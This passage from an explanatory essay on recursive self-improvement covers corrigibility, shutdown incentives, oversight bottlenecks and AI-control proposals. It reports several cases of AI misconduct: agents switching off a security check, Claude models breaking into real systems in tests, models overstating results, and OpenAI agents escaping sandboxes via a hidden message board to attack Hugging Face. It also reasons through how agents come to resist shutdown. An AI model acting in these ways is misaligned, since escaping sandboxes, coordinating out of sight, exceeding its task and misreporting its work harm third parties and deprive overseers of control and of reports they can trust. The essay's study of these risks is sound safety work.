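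One corrupted agent of each type then evolved for another four to ten generations. After evolving on clean tasks, the three agents still switched off the check in 28, 30 and 30 of 30 attempts. Evolving on a general security benchmark made almost no difference. Evolving on tasks designed to penalize this fault reduced the figures to 8, 0 and 0, but only Hyperagents deleted the instruction completely.

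Thompson's compiler was itself corrupt and kept putting the fault back. Here, by contrast, the reported instructions concerned how the agent wrote code for its tasks, and they survived because agents without them did not score better on the later tests. A fault can therefore last without anyone corrupting the improvement mechanism, if that mechanism removes only what lowers the score.

There is less evidence on what happens when the safeguard itself evolves. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent's skills and the program that graded them changed together. After the researchers removed the fixed reference points, almost every case passed one measure of report quality.

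### Traits that pass through training data

A new model can also inherit traits from an old one by training on its output. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a liking for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything but the numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60% of its answers, up from 12% before the training. A misaligned model also passed on some of its misalignment through numbers that looked harmless.

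Removing objectionable text from the training data would not prevent this, because the data contains none. However, the effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different starting weights, so a successor trained from scratch should be less exposed than one adapted from the same base.

Bias can also grow this way. Pu and colleagues cite a test in which a system learned to classify gender from generated images, and its accuracy gaps between racial and age groups widened over ten generations. In another test, a language model's political bias in choosing news grew over three updates, and did so faster with generated data than with real data.

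### The arithmetic of accumulation

Anthropic worries that rare lapses could compound as models build their successors, and arithmetic partly explains why. If a safeguard has a 99% chance of surviving each redesign, its chance of surviving *n* redesigns is $0.99^n$, which is 90% after 10, about 60% after 50 and 37% after 100. To have a 95% chance of surviving 50 redesigns, it would need about a 99.9% chance each time. If a system needed ten separate safeguards, each with a 99% chance per redesign, the chance that all ten lasted 50 redesigns would be less than 1%.

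This calculation assumes that the risk is the same in every generation, that each generation is independent of the others, and that a lost safeguard never comes back. All three assumptions are doubtful. In Zhao's agents, most of the damage happened early, so extrapolating from the early losses would overstate the later ones. The customer-service agent, by contrast, showed no damage for 50 rounds and then collapsed.

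If each redesign independently has a 99% chance of preserving a system's safeguards, the chance that they survive 50 redesigns is about 60%. The result is different if one fixed proof checker guards every generation and we are 99% confident that the checker is sound. The chance of survival then stays at 99% however many generations follow, because the only uncertainty is whether the checker is sound. A system in which every generation also rewrites its own checker is closer to the 60% case.

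A later generation may also regain a lost safeguard. If each generation has a 1% chance of losing a safeguard and a 10% chance of recovering it once lost, the chance that it is in place settles at 10/(10 + 1), or about 91%. Judging by Roesner and Kohno's agents, the chance of recovery can be close to zero unless someone is testing for that particular fault.

Testing changes the result by catching losses before a new version replaces the old one. If tests catch a fraction *c* of losses and the developers then go back to the previous version, the chance of survival is approximately

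$$\bigl(1 - 0.01(1-c)\bigr)^{n}$$

| Share of losses that tests catch | Chance of survival after 50 generations |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| 25% | 69% |
| 60% | 82% |
| 90% | 95% |

The middle rows are based on results from Pu and colleagues, who report that a coding project's own tests rejected 25.3% of the revisions that changed an agent's behaviour, while test suites built by an automated search rejected 59.9% and wrongly rejected 4% of harmless revisions. These figures cover any change in behaviour, and a lost safeguard could be easier or harder to detect.

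The formula also assumes that tests miss losses at random. In practice a test misses the same losses every time, so *c* may be 90% for one safeguard and zero for another. And a successor that recognises tests could lose a safeguard and still pass.

Developers also have to choose which earlier version to compare each new one with. Suppose an agent refuses 99% of harmful requests, and the rule allows each new version to be one percentage point worse than the last, since small differences may be noise. After 50 generations, the agent could be refusing only 49% despite passing every check. If each version were compared with the first under the same one-point allowance, a decline this steady would fail the check at the second generation.

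In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) had a small language model revise its answers to 189 coding, mathematics and truthfulness tasks for up to 20 cycles. A monitor they built measured how far each answer had moved from the first in meaning, vocabulary, format and statistical pattern, and stopped the revisions if the combined score passed 0.44 or other warning signs appeared. Quality rose by 18.3% in coding and 16.8% in mathematics, with no broken rules. Truthfulness improved by only 3.8%, and its tasks produced all 170 violations, more than half of them fabrications. This fits the worry that easily checked qualities survive better than those that are hard to check.

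The paper is weak evidence that such a monitor works, because the improvement came through prompts, the weights never changed, and there was no comparison group without the monitor. It also gives the share of tasks that settled within the limit as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. A more basic problem is that distance from the first answer isn't the same as misalignment. Correcting a bad answer also increases that distance, and if the first version was already misaligned, staying close to it doesn't show that the system is aligned.

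Rollback depends on someone noticing the fault, and it can't undo harm that has already happened. It also has to remove every source of the fault. If developers restore an agent's old code but keep the memory, training data or improvement mechanism that caused the fault, the next generation can acquire it again, just as Thompson's compiler put its back door into programs compiled from clean source code.

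## What it means to control a system that changes itself

People can go back to an earlier version of a system only if they can stop the current one. Karpathy could have stopped Autoresearch at any time. It may be harder to stop a system that plans better than its developers and writes much of the software it runs on. Whether people still control such a system depends on what they want to be able to do to it.

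### Ordering, vetoing, limiting and delegating

An engineer responsible for a self-improving coding system could order every change herself. She could review the changes the system proposes and veto the bad ones. She could set limits, such as a spending cap and a list of files the system can't touch, and let it make any change within them. Or she could leave every decision to the system, trusting that it shares her aims.

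A person who orders every change to a system must know which changes would help, so the system improves no faster than she can think of improvements. If she instead vetoes proposed changes, she only has to recognise bad ones, though this gets harder as the proposals get cleverer. Setting limits works if she foresees what needs limiting. If she delegates the changes to the system, she needs to know little about the work but a lot about the system's goals. Karpathy relied mostly on limits, letting his agent edit only one file and train for five minutes at a time.

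*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) defines control broadly enough to cover all of these, as one system's ability to influence another so as to reach desired states. Those states need not be good. People often make unsafe choices, so control alone doesn't guarantee safety.

### Yampolskiy's four types

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) classifies control by how a system responds to an order, such as a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it uses common sense and pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at a gym without being told to, because it calculates that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

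He argued that none of these types gives people both full control and full safety, writing that "Humanity is either protected or respected, but not both." A car under explicit control carries out dangerous orders, and no machine can obey the order "Disobey!" A car under delegated control may be good for its passengers, but they aren't in charge of it. The other two types trade some control for some safety.

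The paradoxical order proves as little here as it does in Haider's argument, but the trade-off is more convincing. A system that can overrule a foolish order can also overrule a sensible one that it has misjudged. Still, people don't lose control of a system whenever it overrules them. A lift that won't open its doors between floors overrules its passengers, and nobody thinks they have lost control of it. Yampolskiy allowed that people could give up some capability in return for some control, and that the resulting system could be very beneficial with only limited risk. He didn't count this as a solution because he was considering the hardest case, a superintelligence that improves itself, and thought that partial safety amounts to no safety when humanity's existence is at stake.

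Engineers normally aim for adequate control, in which failures are rare enough and people can recover from most of them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Yampolskiy quotes, thought solving the safety problem well enough to move forward was feasible but not easy. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) likewise set aside the two extremes, explicit and delegated control, and ask whether developers can keep the two types of control between them.

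Adequate control of a self-improving system has to cover all its successors. According to a test from Yudkowsky that Yampolskiy quotes, a proof that stable goals are impossible would have to show that no AI can modify itself many times with a total chance of failure that is known to be low. Yampolskiy's four types of control don't show this, but keeping the total risk low is still demanding, because small risks add up over many redesigns.

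### Corrigibility

An agent that protects its goal, like the one that Everitt and colleagues call "realistic", would also resist its own developers if they tried to correct a mistake in that goal. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked how to build one that wouldn't. They called an agent corrigible if it meets at least four conditions:

1. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
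2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the damage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems. It may therefore create new agents only if they are corrigible too.

The fourth condition matters most for recursive self-improvement because a system could meet the other three for as long as it runs and still produce a successor that meets none of them.

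Corrigibility also requires specifying who may give orders. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority over it, from a submissive one, which follows anyone's instructions, including malicious ones. Even an agent that defers to the right people may do harm if those people are careless.

### Why the simple fixes fail

It is better to design an agent with no reason to deceive anyone than to penalise deception. Soares and colleagues objected to such penalties because an agent with a reason to mislead its programmers would look for ways of misleading them that the penalty doesn't cover. They compared the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

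You could also reward the agent for shutting down when told to. Suppose its work is worth 10 points, there is a 30% chance that someone will press the shutdown button, and the agent can give up one point to trick people into not pressing it. If shutting down earns nothing, the agent expects 7 points from behaving honestly and 9 from the trick. If shutting down earns 20, it expects 13 from behaving honestly and 19 from giving up a point to provoke people into pressing the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. Any reward between about 6.7 and 11.4 makes honesty the better choice in this example. But the fewer points the tricks take, the closer the reward has to be to 10, and the right reward changes whenever the value the agent expects from continuing its work changes.

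A technique called utility indifference keeps adjusting the reward automatically. Let $U_N$ be the agent's normal goal and $U_S$ a goal that rewards a proper shutdown. For each action *a*, the agent gets $U_N$ if nobody presses the button, and $U_S + f(a)$ if somebody does, where

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a]$$

The correction *f* makes the pressed and unpressed cases equally valuable to the agent on average, so the agent gains nothing by preventing or causing a press merely to get from one case to the other. The agent also shuts down when someone presses the button.

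If an agent's goal is corrected so that being shut down is worth as much to it as continuing to work, the agent has no reason to make its successors stoppable. Suppose it is writing software for construction machinery. If the machines obey the shutdown button, the work is worth 99 and a shutdown is worth 50. If they ignore it, the work is worth 100, because the software was slightly quicker to write, and pressing the button is worth −1,000, because the machines keep going. The correction adds 49 in the first case and 1,100 in the second, so pressing the button is worth 99 with stoppable machines and 100 with unstoppable ones. The agent therefore makes the machines unstoppable. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent won't give up any value under its normal goal, however small, to keep its successors stoppable.

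Utility indifference also rewards an agent for arranging to have its own button pressed when there is bad news. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5 points. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, then the coin has always landed heads when the button isn't pressed, so the agent values building the arm at 10 points.

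### The off-switch game

Soares and colleagues also doubted that making an agent uncertain about its goal would help. An agent that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, yet still resist anyone who tries to stop it drugging people. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that uncertainty can help when a machine tries to maximise what is good for a person, doesn't know exactly what that is, and treats her use of the off switch as evidence about it.

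The machine considering an action has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the switch; turn itself off, which is worth 0; or tell the person what it plans to do and let her decide. Suppose it calculates a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −20, and suppose she knows which is true.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Turning itself off is worth 0.
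- Deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad.

The machine does best by leaving the switch alone. If she decided at random, her decision would give the machine no information and no reason to prefer deferring. The advantage of deferring also shrinks if the machine is more confident or she makes mistakes. The table keeps the payoffs of +10 and −20 and assumes that she makes the wrong choice equally often whether the action is good or bad.

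| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring if she never errs | Deferring if she errs 10% of the time | Error rate above which deferring is no longer best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.6 | 43% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.89 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0% |

A machine that is certain about what a person wants gains nothing by asking her, and does worse if she ever answers wrongly. Sometimes people want a machine that doesn't ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. But the car would reason the same way if its certainty were mistaken.

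This is a problem for self-improving systems. If each successor knows more about what people want, while people make as many mistakes as before, the successors move down the table. A successor that is merely overconfident about what people want also moves down. Designers can't solve this by making every successor very unsure, because a very unsure system would have to ask about everything. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a useful machine needs a fine balance of uncertainty.

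The result also depends on the person being the machine's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. The machine must also already be trying to do what is good for the person, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes achieving this as a difficult open problem.

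### Learning from being interrupted

A system may also learn to avoid its off switch without planning to. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it gets nothing. Trips outside therefore bring only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended.

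They called an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again. Some learning rules already have this property. After each action, an agent updates its estimate of the action's value from the reward *r* and the value *Q* of what comes next, with later rewards discounted by a factor *γ*. Two standard rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, aim at slightly different targets:

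$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

Q-learning updates its value estimates using the best action available in the next situation, even if an interruption forces the agent to do something else. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes, so it learns to expect interruptions and avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not, but that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its updates use the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption.

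The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite set of situations, each reachable from every other, and an agent that keeps exploring all of them. It also assumes that the designers gave the agent the right rewards. The button can't always work at first, because constant interruptions would stop the agent exploring. The proof for an idealised agent that can learn any computable, deterministic environment uses a button that fails with probability about 1/log *t* at step *t*. After a million steps, the button would still fail about 7% of the time.

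*The Veto Variable* (2026) emphasises that the guarantee covers only particular algorithms and holds only in the limit. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether it extends to policy search, which adjusts an agent's behaviour directly. Developers now commonly train language models with such methods. *Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) raises a more basic objection, which is that an agent that plans for results in the world can work out that it must keep running to get them, even if it hasn't learned from past interruptions.

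### Newer designs

Later work has tried to relax the conditions or change what the agent values. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed agents that compare only futures in which they run for the same length of time, so that they wouldn't give anything up to run for longer. *Corrigibility Transformation* objects that this can reduce performance and that such an agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. It instead proposes a way to convert any goal into one that accepts updates, using the agent's own predictions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires agents to accept shutdown requests only in specified circumstances. It also drops the rule that they must never cause a request, since an agent about to cause a catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it.

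The most complete proposal is Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025). Nayebi proved that no agent maximising a single reward can meet all the shutdown conditions in every environment of a broad class, and replaced the single reward with five ranked scores. In order of priority, the scores reward waiting for permission, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task.

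The weights ensure that the lower-priority scores can't outweigh waiting for permission. If the task score runs from −1 to 1, for example, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 would work. An agent that acted without permission would lose 14 points and could gain at most 13 on truth, caution and the task together. Nayebi proved that, for a single decision, an agent with such weights always waits, tells the truth and leaves the switch alone.

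The guarantee for longer tasks is much weaker. It allows for small errors in the scores, but the theorem as stated requires safety margins so wide that they are possible only if the agent values a reward one step later at less than a ninth of the same reward now. The bound on the chance of failure then grows more than ninefold with each extra step. The guarantee therefore gives almost no assurance about an agent that works for hours, though ranking safety above the task may still be a good idea.

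These designs are mostly theoretical, and it is unclear how much current models resist shutdown. Uuk and colleagues reviewed experiments on systems released up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation as only "weakly plausible", because it came from few studies or narrow settings.

### What lapses when the improvement mechanism changes

Safe interruptibility depends on the learning rule, which a self-improving system may revise. Q-learning is safely interruptible and standard Sarsa is not, though their update rules differ by only one term. In a small example that Orseau and Armstrong constructed, an agent that behaves as if nobody will interrupt it earns a reward of less than 1.75 when people interrupt it often, while one that avoids interruptions earns 1.8. An improvement mechanism that keeps whichever version earns more would keep the agent that avoids interruptions.

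The incentive to defer in the off-switch game could disappear just as easily. Asking a person takes time, so a version that asks less often may look like an improvement. An agent designed with utility indifference has no reason to pass its shutdown behaviour on to its successors.

Nayebi's guarantees extend to successors provided that every new agent inherits the five scores word for word. If someone can overwrite the scores, no general procedure can tell whether the altered agent will ever violate the conditions, for the same reason that no general procedure can detect harm. An efficient check can determine whether an agent will violate them within a fixed number of steps, but an agent that first violates them just after the last step would pass.

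Limits set in advance last longer if something outside the system enforces them. Pu and colleagues warn that a system able to change how it improves itself may also change the procedures for auditing it and rolling it back, so earlier checks may no longer apply. Developers could prevent this by keeping those procedures fixed, as Amin does with the proof checker, though fixed procedures can't improve.

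*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that a superintelligent agent would accept constraints only if it values accepting them, can't break them at any level of intelligence, or isn't intelligent enough to break them. Self-improvement steadily undermines the third condition, and nobody has shown how to build constraints that hold at any level of intelligence. Control then depends on the agent's values, which brings back the alignment problem. The paper adds that an agent might reason its way to accepting correction because human trust is useful to it. But an agent that accepted correction only for that reason might stop once it no longer needed the trust.

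The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano was more hopeful. As *The Veto Variable* describes his view, training that rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could plausibly make corrigibility a stable attractor, a state that a system returns to after small disturbances. If so, a successor that was slightly less corrigible than its parent would tend to recover. Roesner and Kohno's agents mostly failed to recover on their own from the instruction to switch off a security check, but nobody had trained them to defer to people, so the experiment doesn't test Christiano's idea directly.

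## Human oversight of AI that builds AI

An AI system that accepts correction still needs people to notice what is wrong with it. At an AI company, engineers, managers and safety staff do this job, and they now have to keep up with agents that write most of the code and run many of the experiments.

### Where people can step in

People make several decisions between one model and the next. They choose what to build and what counts as success. They allocate compute to experiments and large training runs, approve the start of each run, and can stop it partway. They decide which results to trust and which changes to keep. Finally, they decide whether to release the model, usually to their own staff first and then to the public.

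Some of these decisions depend much more on AI than others. An executive can block an experiment without understanding it by refusing compute, because an agent can't train a model without chips. A researcher has to understand a result to judge it, and her knowledge of it may come largely from an agent's write-up. In Epoch AI's test of AI research, the models overstated their results in their write-ups.

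In June 2026 Anthropic described the human role in building AI as shrinking towards choosing and judging. It had also tested whether Claude could take over some of the choosing, using 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction. Several Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's choice was better. The best model's choice was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But Anthropic had picked those moments because the researcher had chosen badly. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the models' choices were judged better only about 20% of the time.

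### When review can't keep up

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's systems as in 2024. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' code would now need eight hours to read it with the same care. She could skim the code, hold most of it back, or let an AI read it. Anthropic found that human review had become a bottleneck, and now has Claude check every proposed change for bugs and security flaws.

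Anthropic estimates that this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. That is a gain, but most of the bugs would still have got through. The test also used code written by the company's engineers, so it doesn't show how well Claude catches its own mistakes. One employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

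People also use AI to help look for misbehaviour, and these searches can miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the real internet. The first search for such cases, which an AI agent helped with, covered about 141,000 test transcripts but missed a batch. Staff found that batch, which contained the fourth case, only when they were gathering transcripts to show METR, the outside evaluator.

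Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the four known cases again and no others as serious. A person reading one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read the 9.2 million, so reviewing them all without AI would have been impractical. People can still check Claude's review by reading a random sample of the transcripts or planting cases that it should find. Finding the four known cases was a check of this kind, though it shows only that Claude can find similar cases.

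An approval is worth little if the person giving it had no way to find a reason to refuse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the danger from Claude models. This review is harmless as one opinion among several, but it can't replace a check by someone who doesn't rely on Claude.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI runs its models' tasks in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a program can access. In July 2026, agents escaped from these sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

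According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began during training. On 12 May, an agent that was meant to work alone left a note for other agents on an internal service that supplies software. Other agents began using the service the same way, and it became a message board where they shared discoveries, including ways to reach the internet.

By July a research model was using a rebuilt version of the board during a cybersecurity test. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents looked for answers elsewhere, and by 12 July they had gained control of many Hugging Face servers. Most of these agents already had the answer the test asked for, so the break-in did not raise their scores. They wrongly believed that the grader also checked how they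 had found it.

Some agents refused to take part. Another hesitated because attacking a real company went beyond its task. A second agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent took this as authorisation, though no person had given any.

OpenAI's staff missed several chances to stop it. In late May, one team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the next alarm didn't know how significant this was. On 4 July the agents' heavy activity knocked out the software service. Security staff closed the holes they had found and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. The tests resumed, and within days the agents had made a new board. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, as Bailey (2026) recounts in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into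 Another Company*. The alert that led OpenAI to the cause came on 19 July, 68 days after the first note.

The people who let the tests resume in early July could have refused, but they lacked the information that would have made them do so. OpenAI already used AI monitors to read agents' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in these tests. When it ran its current monitors on the test records, it found that they would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because the investigators had already improved the monitors using what they learned from the incident.

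A careful release decision would not have helped either, because a research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. Its habits had probably come partly from training. During one run that contributed to the model, training rewarded attempts to cheat by probing the test systems, and these attempts became more common. The agents weren't building a successor, but their own training had reinforced some of the behaviour that later got out of control.

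OpenAI quarantined the model's weights and delayed its most advanced training. In late August its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol trains or takes a test with tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule may matter more than the extra monitoring, because staff who are unsure must now stop the agents, which could previously keep running while people investigated. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

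METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, that agents inside leading AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. OpenAI's message board was growing in those same months. On 23 July two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the act would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems.

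### What the companies' risk assessments rest on

According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in its previous report to "low". It kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models had scored close to the maximum on the best tests.

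METR reviewed the misalignment section in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

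Anthropic's own argument is similar. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Later, it says only that it is "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from a model with severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If safety depends mostly on what a model can't do, each more capable successor weakens the case for safety, and recursive self-improvement is a way to produce such successors quickly.

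Safety frameworks are supposed to deal with this by setting thresholds in advance, levels of ability at which a company must reassess the danger or add protections. One such threshold might be a certain speed-up of the company's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, saying it looked as though the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

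Anthropic's obligations after crossing a threshold are less clear. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes the current policy as regular risk reports and a safety roadmap, with sign-off by senior executives, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust on big advances. He reads it as a plan that the company can change at any time. The older version committed Anthropic to slow or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. The new one dropped this commitment, and Anthropic now assesses itself when it crosses a threshold.

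OpenAI warned in December 2025 that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers don't share information about it, according to Axios. After the Hugging Face incident, the company promised to keep safeguards ahead of capabilities, "including pacing capabilities when needed".

Rules like these also depend on staff willing to invoke them. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October and argued that people should look beyond particular rules and laws to the companies' culture, as Mowshowitz recounts in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. At about the same time, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust. The researchers dispute its account, and OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

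### Letting AI do the alignment research

If AI speeds up the work that makes models more capable while people do safety research at the old pace, safety will fall behind. The obvious answer is to use AI for safety research too, and there is some evidence that it can help.

Anthropic had a team of Claude agents work on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than they are. The researchers scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's performance on its own and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

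*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that trained models to stop one bad behavior at a time, such as deceiving or flattering users. The researchers chose these failures partly because tests for them already existed. They rejected any method that made a model noticeably worse at general tasks, then tried the best remaining one on a test the agents hadn't worked with. They also detected cheating in 2.4% of cases and excluded those.

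Much of alignment research has no such tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of agents helps align the next. People first become confident that Agent 0 isn't scheming, that is, secretly pursuing its own goal. Agent 0 then helps produce the evidence that Agent 1 isn't scheming, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and people hand over more of the work each time. Each round ends with an estimate of the chance that the next agent is scheming, and the company deploys that agent if the chance is low enough.

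Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute thought using agents to do AI safety research could go catastrophically wrong even if no agent ever sabotaged anything. The resulting safety estimate depends on tasks that have no clear right answer and that people are systematically bad at judging. For example, somebody has to decide how much an honesty test on a small model shows about a much larger one. If people reward agents for answers that look right, the remaining mistakes will be the ones people tend to miss. Agents may also make mistakes no person would make, such as naming a file so that the model can tell it is in a test for scheming.

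Even if each study is sound, combining their results can lead to overconfidence. Suppose you start with even odds that Agent 1 is scheming, and ten studies each produce a result that is three times as likely if it isn't. If the studies are independent, the odds against scheming become $3^{10}$, or 59,049 to 1. Now suppose that all ten rest on one assumption about how models work, and that after reading them you should still give a 10% chance that the assumption is false, in which case the studies provide no evidence either way. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, half of that 10%, which is roughly 3,000 times what you would calculate by treating the studies as independent. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share assumptions, and nobody may notice which ones.

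Human researchers make these errors as well. For much of the nineteenth century, physicists believed that light travels through an invisible "ether", and later experiments corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues worry that errors in alignment research may not be corrected in time, because if a company deploys a badly misaligned system based on a wrong estimate, it could be too late to fix the mistake.

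Two methods have been proposed for overseeing AI work that people can't reliably judge, and both are unfinished. One is to train agents on similar tasks that people can mark reliably, and hope that the skill carries over. The other is to break a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can make, although someone still has to combine the answers and work out how they depend on each other. A practical test of either method would use tasks that an expert can mark but a novice can't, and check whether a novice with an AI assistant reaches the right answer.

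The argument shows how this could fail, but not how likely that is. I suspect the likelihood depends largely on how much alignment work involves well-measured failures like those the Claude agents fixed. If most of it does, automation could help a great deal before anyone has to make the hard judgements. But deciding whether to trust the next agent is one of those judgements, and it comes up in every generation.

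### Proposals to slow down

People who think oversight is falling behind AI development can try to speed up oversight or slow down development. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed with him. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that the Hugging Face incident was one of his main reasons. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet.

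His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators with "employee-like access" at the companies. The laws would also set a speed limit on AI that improves AI, making a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and that a qualified agency could extend it.

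Burtsev's model of recursive improvement gives a rough idea of how a wait could affect growth. The model caps how much a gain can multiply in each development cycle, so a longer cycle slows growth without stopping it. The table uses the earlier reproduction number of 1.4 and assumes that the wait lengthens the whole cycle.

| Length of cycle without a wait | Most a gain can multiply in a year, no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
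|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Two months | 7.5 | 5.2 | 2.3 |

A fixed wait slows progress only slightly when models take six months to build, but much more when they take two months, which is when people would need the extra time most. The slowdown would be smaller than these build times suggest, because the previous model could continue the research during the wait.

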